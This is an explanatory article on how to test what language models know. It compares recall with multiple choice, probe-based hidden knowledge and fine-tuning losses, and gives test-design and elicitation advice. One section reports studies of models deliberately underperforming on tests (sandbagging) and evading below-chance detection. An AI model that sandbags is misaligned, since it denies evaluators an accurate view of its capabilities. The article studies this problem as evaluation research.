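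Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, there were 26% and 34% of all the facts that they had stored but failed to recall, and reasoning reduced these shares to 11% and 12%. When the smallest Gemma model failed, it was mostly because it had not stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues conclude that most factual errors by the strongest models now come from failed recall. Google and OpenAI have released newer models since, so the percentages may already be out of date. Newer models don't always do better, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure in the table.

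### One success in two, or four in four

The two definitions make the gap look larger than a like-for-like comparison would. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two storage tasks for 99% of the facts, but answer all four open questions correctly for only 66%. The study would then report about a third of the facts as stored but not known, even though all six tasks were equally hard.

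A model that can answer one wording can usually answer the other, so real results are not independent and the definitions probably account for less than this. The published figures for GPT-5 show part of the definitions' effect. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9%, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. Without the reversed questions, its recall failures would fall from about 35% of the stored facts to 17%.

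Even the 17% compares one success in two attempts with two successes in two. The fairest comparison would be between the same question with and without the preceding passage, since only the passage would differ. Some of the difference in scores might still come from inference, because the passages average 116 words and may narrow down a date or a place, although they don't contain the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose answers that nobody could guess from the passage. Asking about events that happened after a model's training would test how well they succeeded.

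When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from half of the replies to as much as 99%, the strongest models still had nearly all the facts stored, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. Three ways of treating partly right replies gave similar results. A second grading model agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 replies. All of these checks kept the rule that one success is enough to count a fact as stored, while recall requires four.

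They also compared the two wordings of each question in 104 statistical tests and found no reliable difference, which shows that neither wording was harder on average. A model could still have got some facts right in only one wording, and requiring it to pass both lowers its score each time that happens.

The definitions also affect the comparison between famous and obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the stored famous facts and 63.3% of the stored obscure ones, a difference of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues infer that obscurity affects recall far more than storage. But if each task were independent and equally hard, a model that passed all four recall tasks at those rates would pass each task about 96% of the time for famous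 facts and 89% for obscure ones. It would then pass at least one of two tasks, which is enough to count as storage, 99.8% and 98.8% of the time. Under these definitions, the same seven-point difference per task would become 21 points for recall and one point for storage.

### Asking the question backwards

Language models often do worse on questions that reverse the direction in which a fact appeared in their training text. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A model may correctly answer who played bass in Love and Money but not which band Bobby Paterson helped to form. In Calderon and colleagues' study, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reversed open questions than on direct ones. In multiple choice, however, nine models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the link in both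 directions, and that the curse is a failure of recall.

Another possible explanation is the difference in lures. The reversed question about Paterson names Friends Again as the musicians' former band, then includes it among the four answers, so a model can reject that answer by reading the question carefully. The lures for the direct question look harder, because two of them, James Grant and Stuart Kerr, were founding members of the right band. The two sets of lures may therefore not be equally difficult, though one pair of questions isn't enough to tell how common this is.

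The scoring limits how much elimination could help. Each model saw each question eight times with the options in different orders, so the right answer appeared twice under each letter. A model that always chose the same letter would score two out of eight and fail. If it guessed afresh each time, it would get five or more right about 3% of the time. Ruling out one lure would raise this to 9%, and ruling out two to 36%. The model also had to pass both wordings. Eliminating one lure would help much more if the model then chose the same answer every time, because it would pass about one question in three.

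Calderon and colleagues also compared direct and reversed questions whose answers were of the same type, such as people or places, and found the same pattern. Differences in answer type, such as fewer dates among the reversed questions, therefore can't alone explain why those questions looked easy in multiple choice. But even within a type, the lures could differ between direct and reversed questions. The answer to a reversed question is often the subject of the Wikipedia article, so it may be more familiar than its lures. Measuring the options-only baseline separately for direct and reversed questions would test this.

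Even if the lures were perfectly matched, the options would still name the correct band, so a model could take each band in turn and recall who played bass in it. This turns the reversed question into four direct ones, so a model that had learned the fact only from band to bassist could still choose correctly. The multiple-choice result shows that the model has stored something that helps it find the answer, but not that it has stored a link from the bassist to the band.

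### What reasoning brings back

Reasoning helped most with the questions that models answered least accurately without it. GPT-5's score on stored facts rose by 19 points for reversed questions and 12 for direct ones, which narrowed the gap from nine points to two. This fits the idea that a reasoning model can think of several bands and check each one in the easier direction. For Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning added 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for famous ones.

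Calderon and colleagues consider three reasons for these gains. Reasoning may make replies more varied, so a right answer turns up more often by luck. It may let a model work out an answer from other facts. Or it may help the model retrieve the fact itself, for example by first writing down related facts as cues.

Greater variety can't be the main explanation in the models trained to reason, because reasoning also increased the number of questions they answered correctly almost every time. The Gemma models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, found a right answer at least once on more questions but gave it less reliably.

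To distinguish retrieval from inference, Calderon and colleagues compared facts that models had stored with facts they had not. By the published percentages, reasoning recovered about 64% of the facts that GPT-5 had stored but did not know, and 17% of those it had neither stored nor known. This favours retrieval, since a model can't retrieve what it has not stored. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because many of the stored facts were near misses. A model could pass three open questions, get four of the eight replies right on the last one, and still count as not knowing the fact, which left reasoning very little to do. Models had usually missed the facts they had not stored by more, and there were only about 100 such facts for GPT-5.

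### Right answers that never appear

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts stored inside the models. They define knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the right answer scores higher. The score can come from what a model expresses, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or from its internal state as it processes the answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if its internal scores rank the answers better than any of its expressed scores do.

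Researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. Each model gave 1,000 answers to each question, and they added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. Another model marked every answer right or wrong.

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma's candidate answers included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight right-wrong pairs. Gemma's probability of producing each answer ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, because "BMW" came first and "Volvo Buses" last. When the researchers instead showed Gemma each answer and measured how strongly it judged the answer correct, it ranked five pairs correctly. A score taken from its internal state ranked all eight correctly.

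Internal scores were higher than every expressed score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average advantage over the best expressed score was 40% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% of pairs to 70%. It was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best expressed score always came from showing the model an answer and asking whether it was right. The difference between identification and reproduction therefore explains part of the gap between internal and expressed knowledge, and most of it for Llama.

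For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. In some of these cases, making up 9% of all the questions, the model's internal score was still higher for the reference answer than for any wrong one. Luck explains little of this where the reference answer had to outscore many wrong ones. On the questions about spouses, for example, the published counts imply that a model gave an average of over 200 different answers per question.

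### Does a probe read knowledge or add it?

The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers inside a model, as the model processes a question and an answer, to estimate whether the answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues had to train the probe on labelled examples, so it might have learned something the model did not know.

The probe is unlikely to have learned the test facts. The researchers removed the test questions from its training set, and for marriages they also made sure that no one who was a subject in one set was an answer in the other. The probe was linear, so it could only take a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. It did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, which would be surprising if it were learning facts one by one.

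For each question, the probe was trained on a right answer and a wrong answer from the same model, mostly on questions the model could answer. It therefore had to distinguish between answers to the same question, and could not succeed just by detecting whether the question was easy for the model. It also could not find the missing answers by preferring those the model was likely to generate, since the model had never generated them.

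But the probe may have learned what a reference answer looks like. The right answers it was trained on matched the reference exactly, and the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes odd answers more common. The reference answers that the researchers later added by hand had the same form as the right answers used in training. This could have helped "Volvo Buses" score higher than badly formed alternatives, though it would have helped less against other well-formed company names.

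The probe also had an advantage over the expressed scores because it was trained on 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the model judging its own answers had only a prompt. With the same examples, the model might have ranked the answers better. Another useful control would be to train the same kind of probe on a model that could not have learned the facts. Any success by that probe would come from the form of the answers or from their general plausibility.

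The results are good evidence that a model's internal state contains information about an answer's correctness that the model doesn't use when it answers. They don't show that the model could find the correct answer, because the probe can only score answers it is given. When the researchers used the probe to choose among 1,000 answers that a model had produced, average accuracy rose from 21.2% (the model's usual answer) to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer where it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

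### The first piece of an answer

A smaller hint can also reveal what a model has stored. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model finish it. A token is the unit in which a language model writes, and may be a whole word or only a letter or two. The researchers tested 16 openly available models on three sets of English questions, leaving out questions with single-token answers because the hint would have been the whole answer.

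The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. In 13 of the 16 models, including the two largest, it corrected 40% to 50%. Random first tokens lowered accuracy in every model, so the gain did not come from simply starting the reply.

However, giving a model the first token of the right answer can help it guess the answer as well as recall it. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with P might guess Paris without knowing the answer. The hint helped less in Russian than in English, probably because the first token of a Russian answer is often a single letter, which narrows down the answer less.

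To separate knowledge from guessing, Sok and colleagues used wrong first tokens as a control. They chose questions where the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates, and paired questions whose answers were of the same type, such as two cities. They then tested each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's. Given the question alone, the model assigned the two tokens about equal probability. If the correct token only helped the model guess, it should have continued both with equal confidence.

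| Model | Answer changed after right start | Answer changed after wrong start | More confident after right start | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% | 28% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% | 20% |

The models abandoned their original answers about as often after a wrong start as after a right one, so changing an answer didn't indicate knowledge. But all four continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one on 60% to 67% of the questions, against 50% by chance. With at least 1,485 questions per model, luck can't explain the difference.

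The last column treats each comparison as a selection test with two alternatives. If a model either recognised the right start or had no preference, it recognised 20% to 33% of the right starts. Some of that may be partial knowledge, since a model that knows only that a painter was Japanese could prefer the start of a Japanese name. Matching the starts for probability should remove much of this effect, because the model's first guess would already reflect what it knew about the painter. For Llama-3.1 8B, the preference also remained after a finer matching of answer types. The control supports the idea that models recognise some answers they can't begin, but the share is well below the 40% to 50% of errors that the hint corrected.

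Sok and colleagues also had the models reason through each question 16 times without a hint. For Llama-3.1 8B, at least one attempt was right for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. They take one right attempt in 16 as a sign that the model had stored the fact, and attribute this criterion to Calderon and colleagues, who instead measured storage without reasoning and required a majority of replies to be right. One right attempt in 16 is a much weaker requirement, and a model can meet it by guessing.

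The models could rarely use this recognition to produce answers by themselves. Llama-3.1 8B improved little when it tried 36 possible first characters and kept the most confident continuation, although at least one continuation was right for two-thirds of the questions. It was usually even more confident in the continuation of its own wrong start.

### Facts invented for the experiment

Nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model knows how often a particular fact appeared in its training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as a cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote 25 facts on each of six subjects, expressed each fact in ten sentences, and trained eight open models on the sentences. They then tested whether each model could state the answer, and whether it could accept right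 answers and reject wrong ones. The training material contained no questions, so it did not train the models in either format.

All eight models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. At some points in training, they judged answers well above chance but produced almost no right ones. A bias towards saying "yes" doesn't explain this result, because the score averages how often a model accepts right answers and how often it rejects wrong ones, so a model that accepted every answer would score only at chance. The score still depends on which wrong answers are used. A model could reject a name it had never seen because it was unfamiliar, but would need to know more to reject the cure for a different disease.

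When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented answers collapsed. Their ability to judge those answers declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, particularly in the larger models. A test of open answers alone would have suggested that the models had forgotten nearly everything.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answer to each invented fact with a new one and continued the training. The models learned to produce the new answer and stopped giving the old one, but when asked to judge the two, they accepted both. An identification test that showed only the new answer would have missed this, because a model can accept the new answer without rejecting the old one. People often report a new fact without mentioning that the old one is no longer true, so models trained on ordinary text may also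 retain both.

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models included GPT-5.4, which is newer than those in Calderon and colleagues' study. For the least documented events, the models could neither produce nor judge the answers. With more coverage they could judge but not produce them, and with the most coverage they could do both. Models gain these abilities in the same order during training, but the evidence from this test is weaker because the answers are numbers. A model that remembers roughly where the stock market stood in 2004 can reject a price that is far too high without knowing the right one. How much it must remember depends on how far the wrong price is from the real one.

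### When fine-tuning seems to erase facts

Developers often adapt a model to a field by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples from that field. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical exam questions with explanations and tested it on general knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 65.03% to 43.95% on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, but rose from 64.82% to 65.51% on the non-medical part of MMLU, which is multiple choice.

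Those two tests use different questions, so the researchers also turned some of the trivia questions into multiple choice. On those questions, open-answer accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The first token of the right answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking.

Much of the fall came from the marking. TriviaQA answers were scored by exact match, so a right answer with extra words counted as wrong. The researchers examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning and wrongly afterwards. In 77.3% of them, the problem was the format or length of the reply. In one example, the model gave the right answer but then added an explanation, as the medical examples had taught it to do. If these 300 are typical and few answers changed from wrong to right, format and length account for about 16 of the 21 points lost.

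The researchers then showed the fine-tuned model four worked examples before each of the 300 questions, and it answered 90.0% of the questions correctly. Four examples can show what kind of reply the tester wants, but they can't teach 270 unrelated facts, so the model must have had nearly all of those facts stored after fine-tuning.

A change in the training method also prevented some of the loss in performance. During fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues trained the model to keep its original word probabilities on Wikipedia passages, after removing those that contained the trivia questions or answers. The model then scored 51.62% on TriviaQA, compared with 43.95% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary training on the same passages lowered the score to 32.87%, so the passages had not supplied the missing answers.

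Stable multiple-choice scores are weaker evidence that the knowledge survived, because the model had just practised thousands of multiple-choice questions, and improved skill with the format could have hidden a small loss of knowledge. The same fine-tuning also lowered the multiple-choice score of Qwen2.5-7B from 64.75% to 49.03% on TruthfulQA, which checks whether models prefer true answers to common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-3B lost almost 13 points on that test, and its exact-match score on TriviaQA fell from 30.57% to 1.04%.

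The fall on TriviaQA supports the claim that, after medical training, Llama stopped giving many answers in the form the marking program accepted. It doesn't establish that the training erased a third of Llama's general knowledge, as a developer who saw only that result might report. Davidson and colleagues' models also lost the ability to produce answers, but a language model graded their replies by meaning, so extra words are less likely to explain that loss. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the facts Llama is most likely to have lost are those tested by the 30 questions it still got wrong after seeing the examples, though a better cue might recover some of those too.

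## Designing a test before drawing a conclusion about capability

A test can support a claim about what a person or system knows only if a different result would have counted against the claim. Testers therefore have to settle most of the design before they see any answers. They first state the claim, then choose formats that could refute it, set baselines, decide the order of the tests, make sure the test-taker is trying, allow enough attempts, score the answers and report the results for every format.

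### State the claim

"This model knows anatomy" could mean that the model can name a bone without help, pick the name from four options, produce the name when given the right cue, or use what it knows to solve a problem. A result that refutes one of these claims may not refute the others, so the tester has to say which one they are testing.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to write down a test's purpose and define precisely what it measures before they run it. The network's ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. NIST, the US standards agency, follows the same order in a draft guide, which it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, adds a step from medical research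 by having testers register their plan before they begin. They can still change the plan if they document the change. Without such a record, a company could try three formats and publish only the highest score.

### Choose formats that could refute it

To show that a subject knows something, a tester needs a format that the subject would fail without that knowledge, which is usually reproduction. Selection is usually better for showing that a subject lacks the knowledge, because the format needs to be one that a knowledgeable subject would pass.

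An invented example shows how different the evidence from the two formats is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a subject has stored a fact. A subject who has stored it writes it down 50% of the time and picks it from four options 95% of the time. A subject who hasn't stored it writes it down by luck 1% of the time and picks it 25% of the time.

| Result | Probability that the fact is stored |
|---|---|
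| Right open answer | 98% |
| Wrong or missing open answer | 34% |
| Right choice among four | 79% |
| Wrong choice among four | 6% |

Reproducing a fact unaided is strong evidence of knowing it, but failing to reproduce it is weak evidence of not knowing it. A well-built selection test detects more of what is stored, so a wrong choice is stronger evidence of not knowing a fact than a blank on a reproduction test. However, the selection test also credits subjects with some facts they never stored. The exact percentages depend on the assumptions. For example, a wrong choice is weaker evidence if an attractive lure misleads people who know the fact.

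A right open answer shows only that the subject could produce that answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task in which an AI agent had to search for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any 16 numbers in order. The aim was to use as few comparisons as possible. The agent wrote out a published network with 60 comparisons and got full marks. This is good evidence that the agent could reproduce the network, but almost no evidence that it could search for one. A better test would set a problem whose solution nobody has published.

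The tester also has to consider how people will use the knowledge. Someone calling an ambulance needs to produce the emergency number, even if they could reliably pick it from a list. A proofreader mostly needs to recognise a misspelling on the page. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that other question types can give a much more complete picture of a model than multiple choice. If the claim is about use, the format closest to that use should carry the most weight, even when another format reveals more stored knowledge.

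### Set baselines and marking rules

Each format needs a score that represents no knowledge of the items. For selection, this may be the chance level, the options-only baseline, or the score of people who have never seen the items. Drawings need both a floor and a ceiling, like those in the scene-drawing study.

Testers should settle the marking rules at the same stage, since a stricter rule can halve a score. If a language model will grade the answers, the International Network advises checking its marks against human marks on a representative sample. The Network also considers comparable marking essential in every test, but allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each can do. A prompt that suits one model may lead another to misunderstand the task.

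### Fix the order of the tests

A memory test can teach people the answers. In an experiment from *Learning new word meanings from story reading*, people came across new word meanings in stories, and some took a test straight afterwards. Those who took a multiple-choice test did better the next day at both choosing the meanings and recalling them from a cue. An immediate recall test clearly improved only later recall. If a tester gives the multiple-choice questions first, the reproduction score will include whatever people learned from them.

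The size of this effect is hard to predict, so testers can't simply subtract it. *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* found that short-answer practice helped students more than restudying if they could retrieve the material during practice, but it detected no advantage for multiple-choice practice. *Supporting comprehension*, however, found that multiple-choice practice improved later understanding of a text more than rereading did, while true/false practice did not.

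Tests can also teach people wrong answers. Across the three experiments in *Sorry, Am I Intruding?*, people who saw false statements on a true/false test became more likely to give that false information as an answer later. The effect was larger when they took the true/false test after studying than before, even though they accepted fewer false statements after studying. Some repeated the false information even after the experimenters told them it was false and gave the correct answer, though this was fairly rare.

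For teachers, the benefit usually outweighs this harm, according to the research summarised in *The retention benefits of cumulative versus non-cumulative midterms in introductory biology*. Both still distort the results when the aim is to measure memory.

An earlier task can lower a reproduction score even if it doesn't show the answers. In *The role of episodic memory sampling in evaluation*, some people recalled lists of seven items before evaluating them, while others evaluated them first. Recall was more accurate when it came first, partly because doing the evaluation first delayed recall.

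When the same people have to take every test, it's best to start with unaided reproduction, then add cues, and end with the test that shows the right answers among the options. This order protects the reproduction score, but trying to reproduce an item may still affect the later choice. Two other designs can help.

With separate groups, each person takes only one test, so taking one test can't affect the score on another. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average. But the experiment needs more people, and it can't show whether a person who chose an answer could also have produced it.

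With a balanced order, half of the people take the tests in one order and half in the other. This works well only if the two tests affect each other equally. Suppose people would score 40% on reproduction and 70% on selection if they took only one test. If taking selection first adds 15 points to reproduction, and taking reproduction first adds three points to selection, the averages over both orders are 47.5% and 71.5%. The gap then appears to be 24 points instead of 30. Comparing only the first test that each person took recovers the 30 points. The scores on the second tests can then show how much the first test affected the second.

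Another option is to test half of the facts in one format and half in the other, then swap the halves for the next person. The facts should be unrelated to each other, because *On the learning benefits of confidence-weighted testing* reports that well-built multiple-choice questions can also improve recall of related information. People often reject a wrong option by remembering which question it would answer.

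Even when each question starts a new conversation, so that the model usually carries nothing over from the last one, a tester can fit the prompt to the test by adjusting it until the model does well on the same questions that will supply the final score. The International Network calls this one of the most common and most serious mistakes in such work. It suggests looking closely at two to five questions and, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the set to improve the prompts and settings while keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final test. With only 200 questions, that would leave 40 to 60 for the final test, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of six to eight percentage points. Writing more questions may be better than splitting a small set.

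### Secure effort

A low score means little if the subject didn't try. Testers can pay for right answers, ask people to guess when unsure, and include questions so easy that anyone who tries will get them right. But some people have a reason to fail, such as those claiming compensation for disability. *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* cites a study in which up to 44.6% of such claimants had abnormal scores on tests of effort. An abnormal score doesn't prove faking, but a clinician who ignored the possibility could misjudge many of these claims.

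Psychologists can use forced-choice questions to test claimed memory loss. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes how this works for a defendant who claims to remember nothing of a crime. The examiner uses police reports and witness statements to write questions about details of the crime, each with one right answer and at least one plausible wrong one. A person with no memory of the crime should score at chance, while someone who remembers it and deliberately picks wrong answers may score far lower.

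Someone who guesses on all 100 questions of a two-choice test will get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of five. The probability of getting 38 or fewer right by guessing is about 1%, found by adding the binomial probabilities for 0 to 38 right answers. A person who scores that low probably knew many of the answers and avoided them.

If 100 people with genuine amnesia took the test, about one would score 38 or lower by luck. That 1% is not the probability that a person with such a score is honest. The calculation also assumes that both answers look equally plausible. Honest people can score below chance when they prefer a particular lure, as they did with C-3PO, so examiners should first try the questions on people who know nothing about the crime. A suspect who knows the answers may have learned them from a newspaper or a police interview rather than at the scene.

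Few fakers score low enough for this method to catch them, so examiners also use tests that look harder than they are. In the Test of Memory Malingering (TOMM), people see 50 line drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. They see the drawings again, repeat the test, and take it a third time about 15 minutes later. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* explains that patients with real brain disorders do quite well, so a score below 45 on the second or third test suggests faking. A score of 40 is therefore suspicious, even though it is far above the 25 expected from guessing.

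The TOMM seldom flags honest people, according to research cited in *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering*, so a score below the cut-off is usually good evidence of faking. It's less clear how many fakers such tests catch. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* notes that some researchers have found lower hit rates with the TOMM than with other measures. *Joint Factor Performance Validity?* reports that the Medical Symptom Validity Test, a short version of another established test, caught only 50% to 62% of the people the longer test flagged.

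These rates depend on how well people understand what the examiner is looking for. Some fakers recognised the purpose of the TOMM. *The Multi-Level Pattern Memory Test (MPMT)* (Omer and Braw, 2021) describes a test whose purpose is harder to recognise, but that test was somewhat worse than the TOMM at telling fakers from honest people.

Ordinary recall scores are poor at distinguishing people who fake memory impairment from real patients. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* examined the total number of words people recalled over five learning rounds. A cut-off of 39 words caught 44% of one group of fakers and 23% of another, but wrongly flagged 25% of the real patients.

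A careful faker can defeat the below-chance test by guessing on every question. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, studied this problem with 73 people pretending to have red-green colour blindness. They note that a substantial share of fakers answer at random on purpose and escape detection. Even someone who avoids the right answer on ten questions out of 100 and guesses on the rest would average 45 and have only about a 10% chance of scoring 38 or lower. So although a score well below chance is strong evidence of knowledge, a score at chance doesn't show that the subject was honest.

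### When a model may be holding back

AI models can also do worse on purpose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) reviews experiments in which models gave wrong answers they could have avoided, either because the experimenters told them to or because a high score would have had unwelcome consequences. These experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

The below-chance method works poorly here too. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) gave three small models general instructions to do badly in four subjects, and no score fell significantly below chance. Two of the models mostly answered as before. The third did worse mainly by favouring certain positions in the list of options, whatever the right answer was. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), studies this preference and warns that a sufficiently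 capable model might imitate an honest pattern of answers as well as an honest score.

Both studies concern models following instructions, and larger models may behave differently. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out a more basic difficulty, which is that underperformance is relative to a capability the tester may not know. Better scores under other conditions would show that the first test missed something, but would not by themselves show that the model held back deliberately.

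### Allow enough attempts, time and tools

Before calling a capability absent, testers need to make a serious effort to bring it out. This effort, called elicitation, covers the choice of task, instructions, cues, attempts and incentives. With AI models it can also include further training and tools such as a programming environment. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, says such methods can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. The institute's researchers start from a baseline and a pilot study, fix obvious failures, try different prompts and tools, and report what didn't help as well as what did. *The Elicitation Game* adds that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in models long after their release.

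The European Union's code of practice for AI companies similarly requires signatories to use at least the best current methods to avoid underestimating a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Their effort must also match what likely misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. Developers have reported measures such as flexible limits on how much text a model can generate in cybersecurity tests, and results over five attempts in some tests of weapons-related knowledge.

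Some failures have little to do with the task. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) gave 11 models the same prompt twice, first with a limit of 1,500 tokens and then with 8,000. Eight of them ran out of tokens before producing a valid answer at the lower limit, but all 11 produced one at the higher limit.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores change as models get more inference compute. It tests six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five sets of difficult tasks, with five runs per task in each condition.

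| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. But the results still show that no single limit suits every test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against computation. If the curve is still rising at the largest amount tested, the final score is not the model's maximum. A flat curve shows only that more of the same kind of effort didn't help.

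Models also differ in how much they gain from a larger budget. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), moving from a low to a high reasoning budget raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on 161 tasks from 32.3% to 55.9%, while GPT-5.4 went from 57.8% to 60.2%. A tester who used only the low setting would have reported a gap of about 25 points between the models, compared with about four at the high setting. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a larger token budget gave one model almost no benefit on cybersecurity tasks. Another model usually gave up long before reaching the limit, so raising the limit further would not help it unless the tester could also get it to keep working.

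Repeated attempts reduce the risk that one unlucky answer decides the result. A subject with a 26% chance of success on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about once in 20. After 100 independent failures, the same calculation puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 3%. These figures apply only to the wording and set-up tested, since a better cue could change the success rate.

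The rule for combining attempts can matter more than their number. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly and gets five attempts, its average score is 30%. It will answer 83% of the questions correctly at least once, but only 16% correctly in most attempts. One success may be enough when the user can check the answers, such as by running code, but someone who asks for a fact and can't check it needs the first answer to be right. Counting any success is especially misleading in selection tests, because a subject who guesses at random each time among four options will be right at least once in five attempts 76% of the time.

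Feedback between attempts makes the test even easier. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and gave credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 9.3 points without feedback and by 25.2 points when the models were told after each answer whether it was right.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns in its *autonomy evals guide* that testers can also overestimate a model's abilities by dismissing real failures as faults in the test. The International Network recommends reading the records of failed and unusual attempts, which can reveal misunderstood instructions, formatting errors and answers that the model found online. It also asks testers to report the model version, the number of attempts and the reasoning setting. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation method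 describes only one test configuration.

### Two hundred facts, an invented case

Suppose a tester wants to measure how much a language model knows about a subject. The tester draws 200 facts at random from a long list and asks about each in a new conversation. The model answers 60 questions correctly (30%) when they are open-ended and 150 (75%) when it chooses from four options. When it sees the options without the questions, it chooses correctly 80 times (40%).

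If the model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, the chance-corrected score is

(0.75 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.667

or about 133 facts. If it can guess as well as it did from the options alone, the corrected score is

(0.75 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.583

or about 117 facts. The lower figure is usually safer, since the options clearly contain clues. It could still be too low, because the model may have used some knowledge of the facts to choose among the options when the question was hidden. It could be too high if the model remembered only enough to rule out some of the lures.

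| Claim | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|
| The model can state about 30% of these facts when asked this way | Yes |
| The model has not stored the other 70% | No, because it chose many of those answers correctly |
| The model can choose the right answer about 75% of the time from options like these | Yes, if the new options contain similar clues |
| The model knows 75% of the facts | No, because that score includes lucky guesses and clues |
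| The model has stored information that helps it answer about 58% to 67% of the questions | Yes, if the assumptions behind the corrections hold |
| The model could state 58% of the facts if asked better | Not without another test of open answers |

The facts are a sample, so the 30% could be off by about six points either way and the 58% by about 11. The gap is still large enough to suggest that the model has stored facts it doesn't produce.

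The tester can learn more by comparing the individual answers. Suppose all 60 facts that the model stated were also among its 150 right choices. It then chose correctly on 90 of the other 140 questions, while the clues in the options would account for about 56. Applying the same correction to these 140 questions gives about 57 facts that the model seems to know well enough to choose but didn't state. The tester can't tell which 57 they are, because the other right choices look the same.

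The next step is to ask those 140 questions again without the options, using different wordings, more attempts and cues that don't give away the answer. If the model now states another 40 facts, the tester can claim that the model can produce at least half of the 200 with that much help. A user who asks once in the original wording should still expect the model to produce only about 30% of them.
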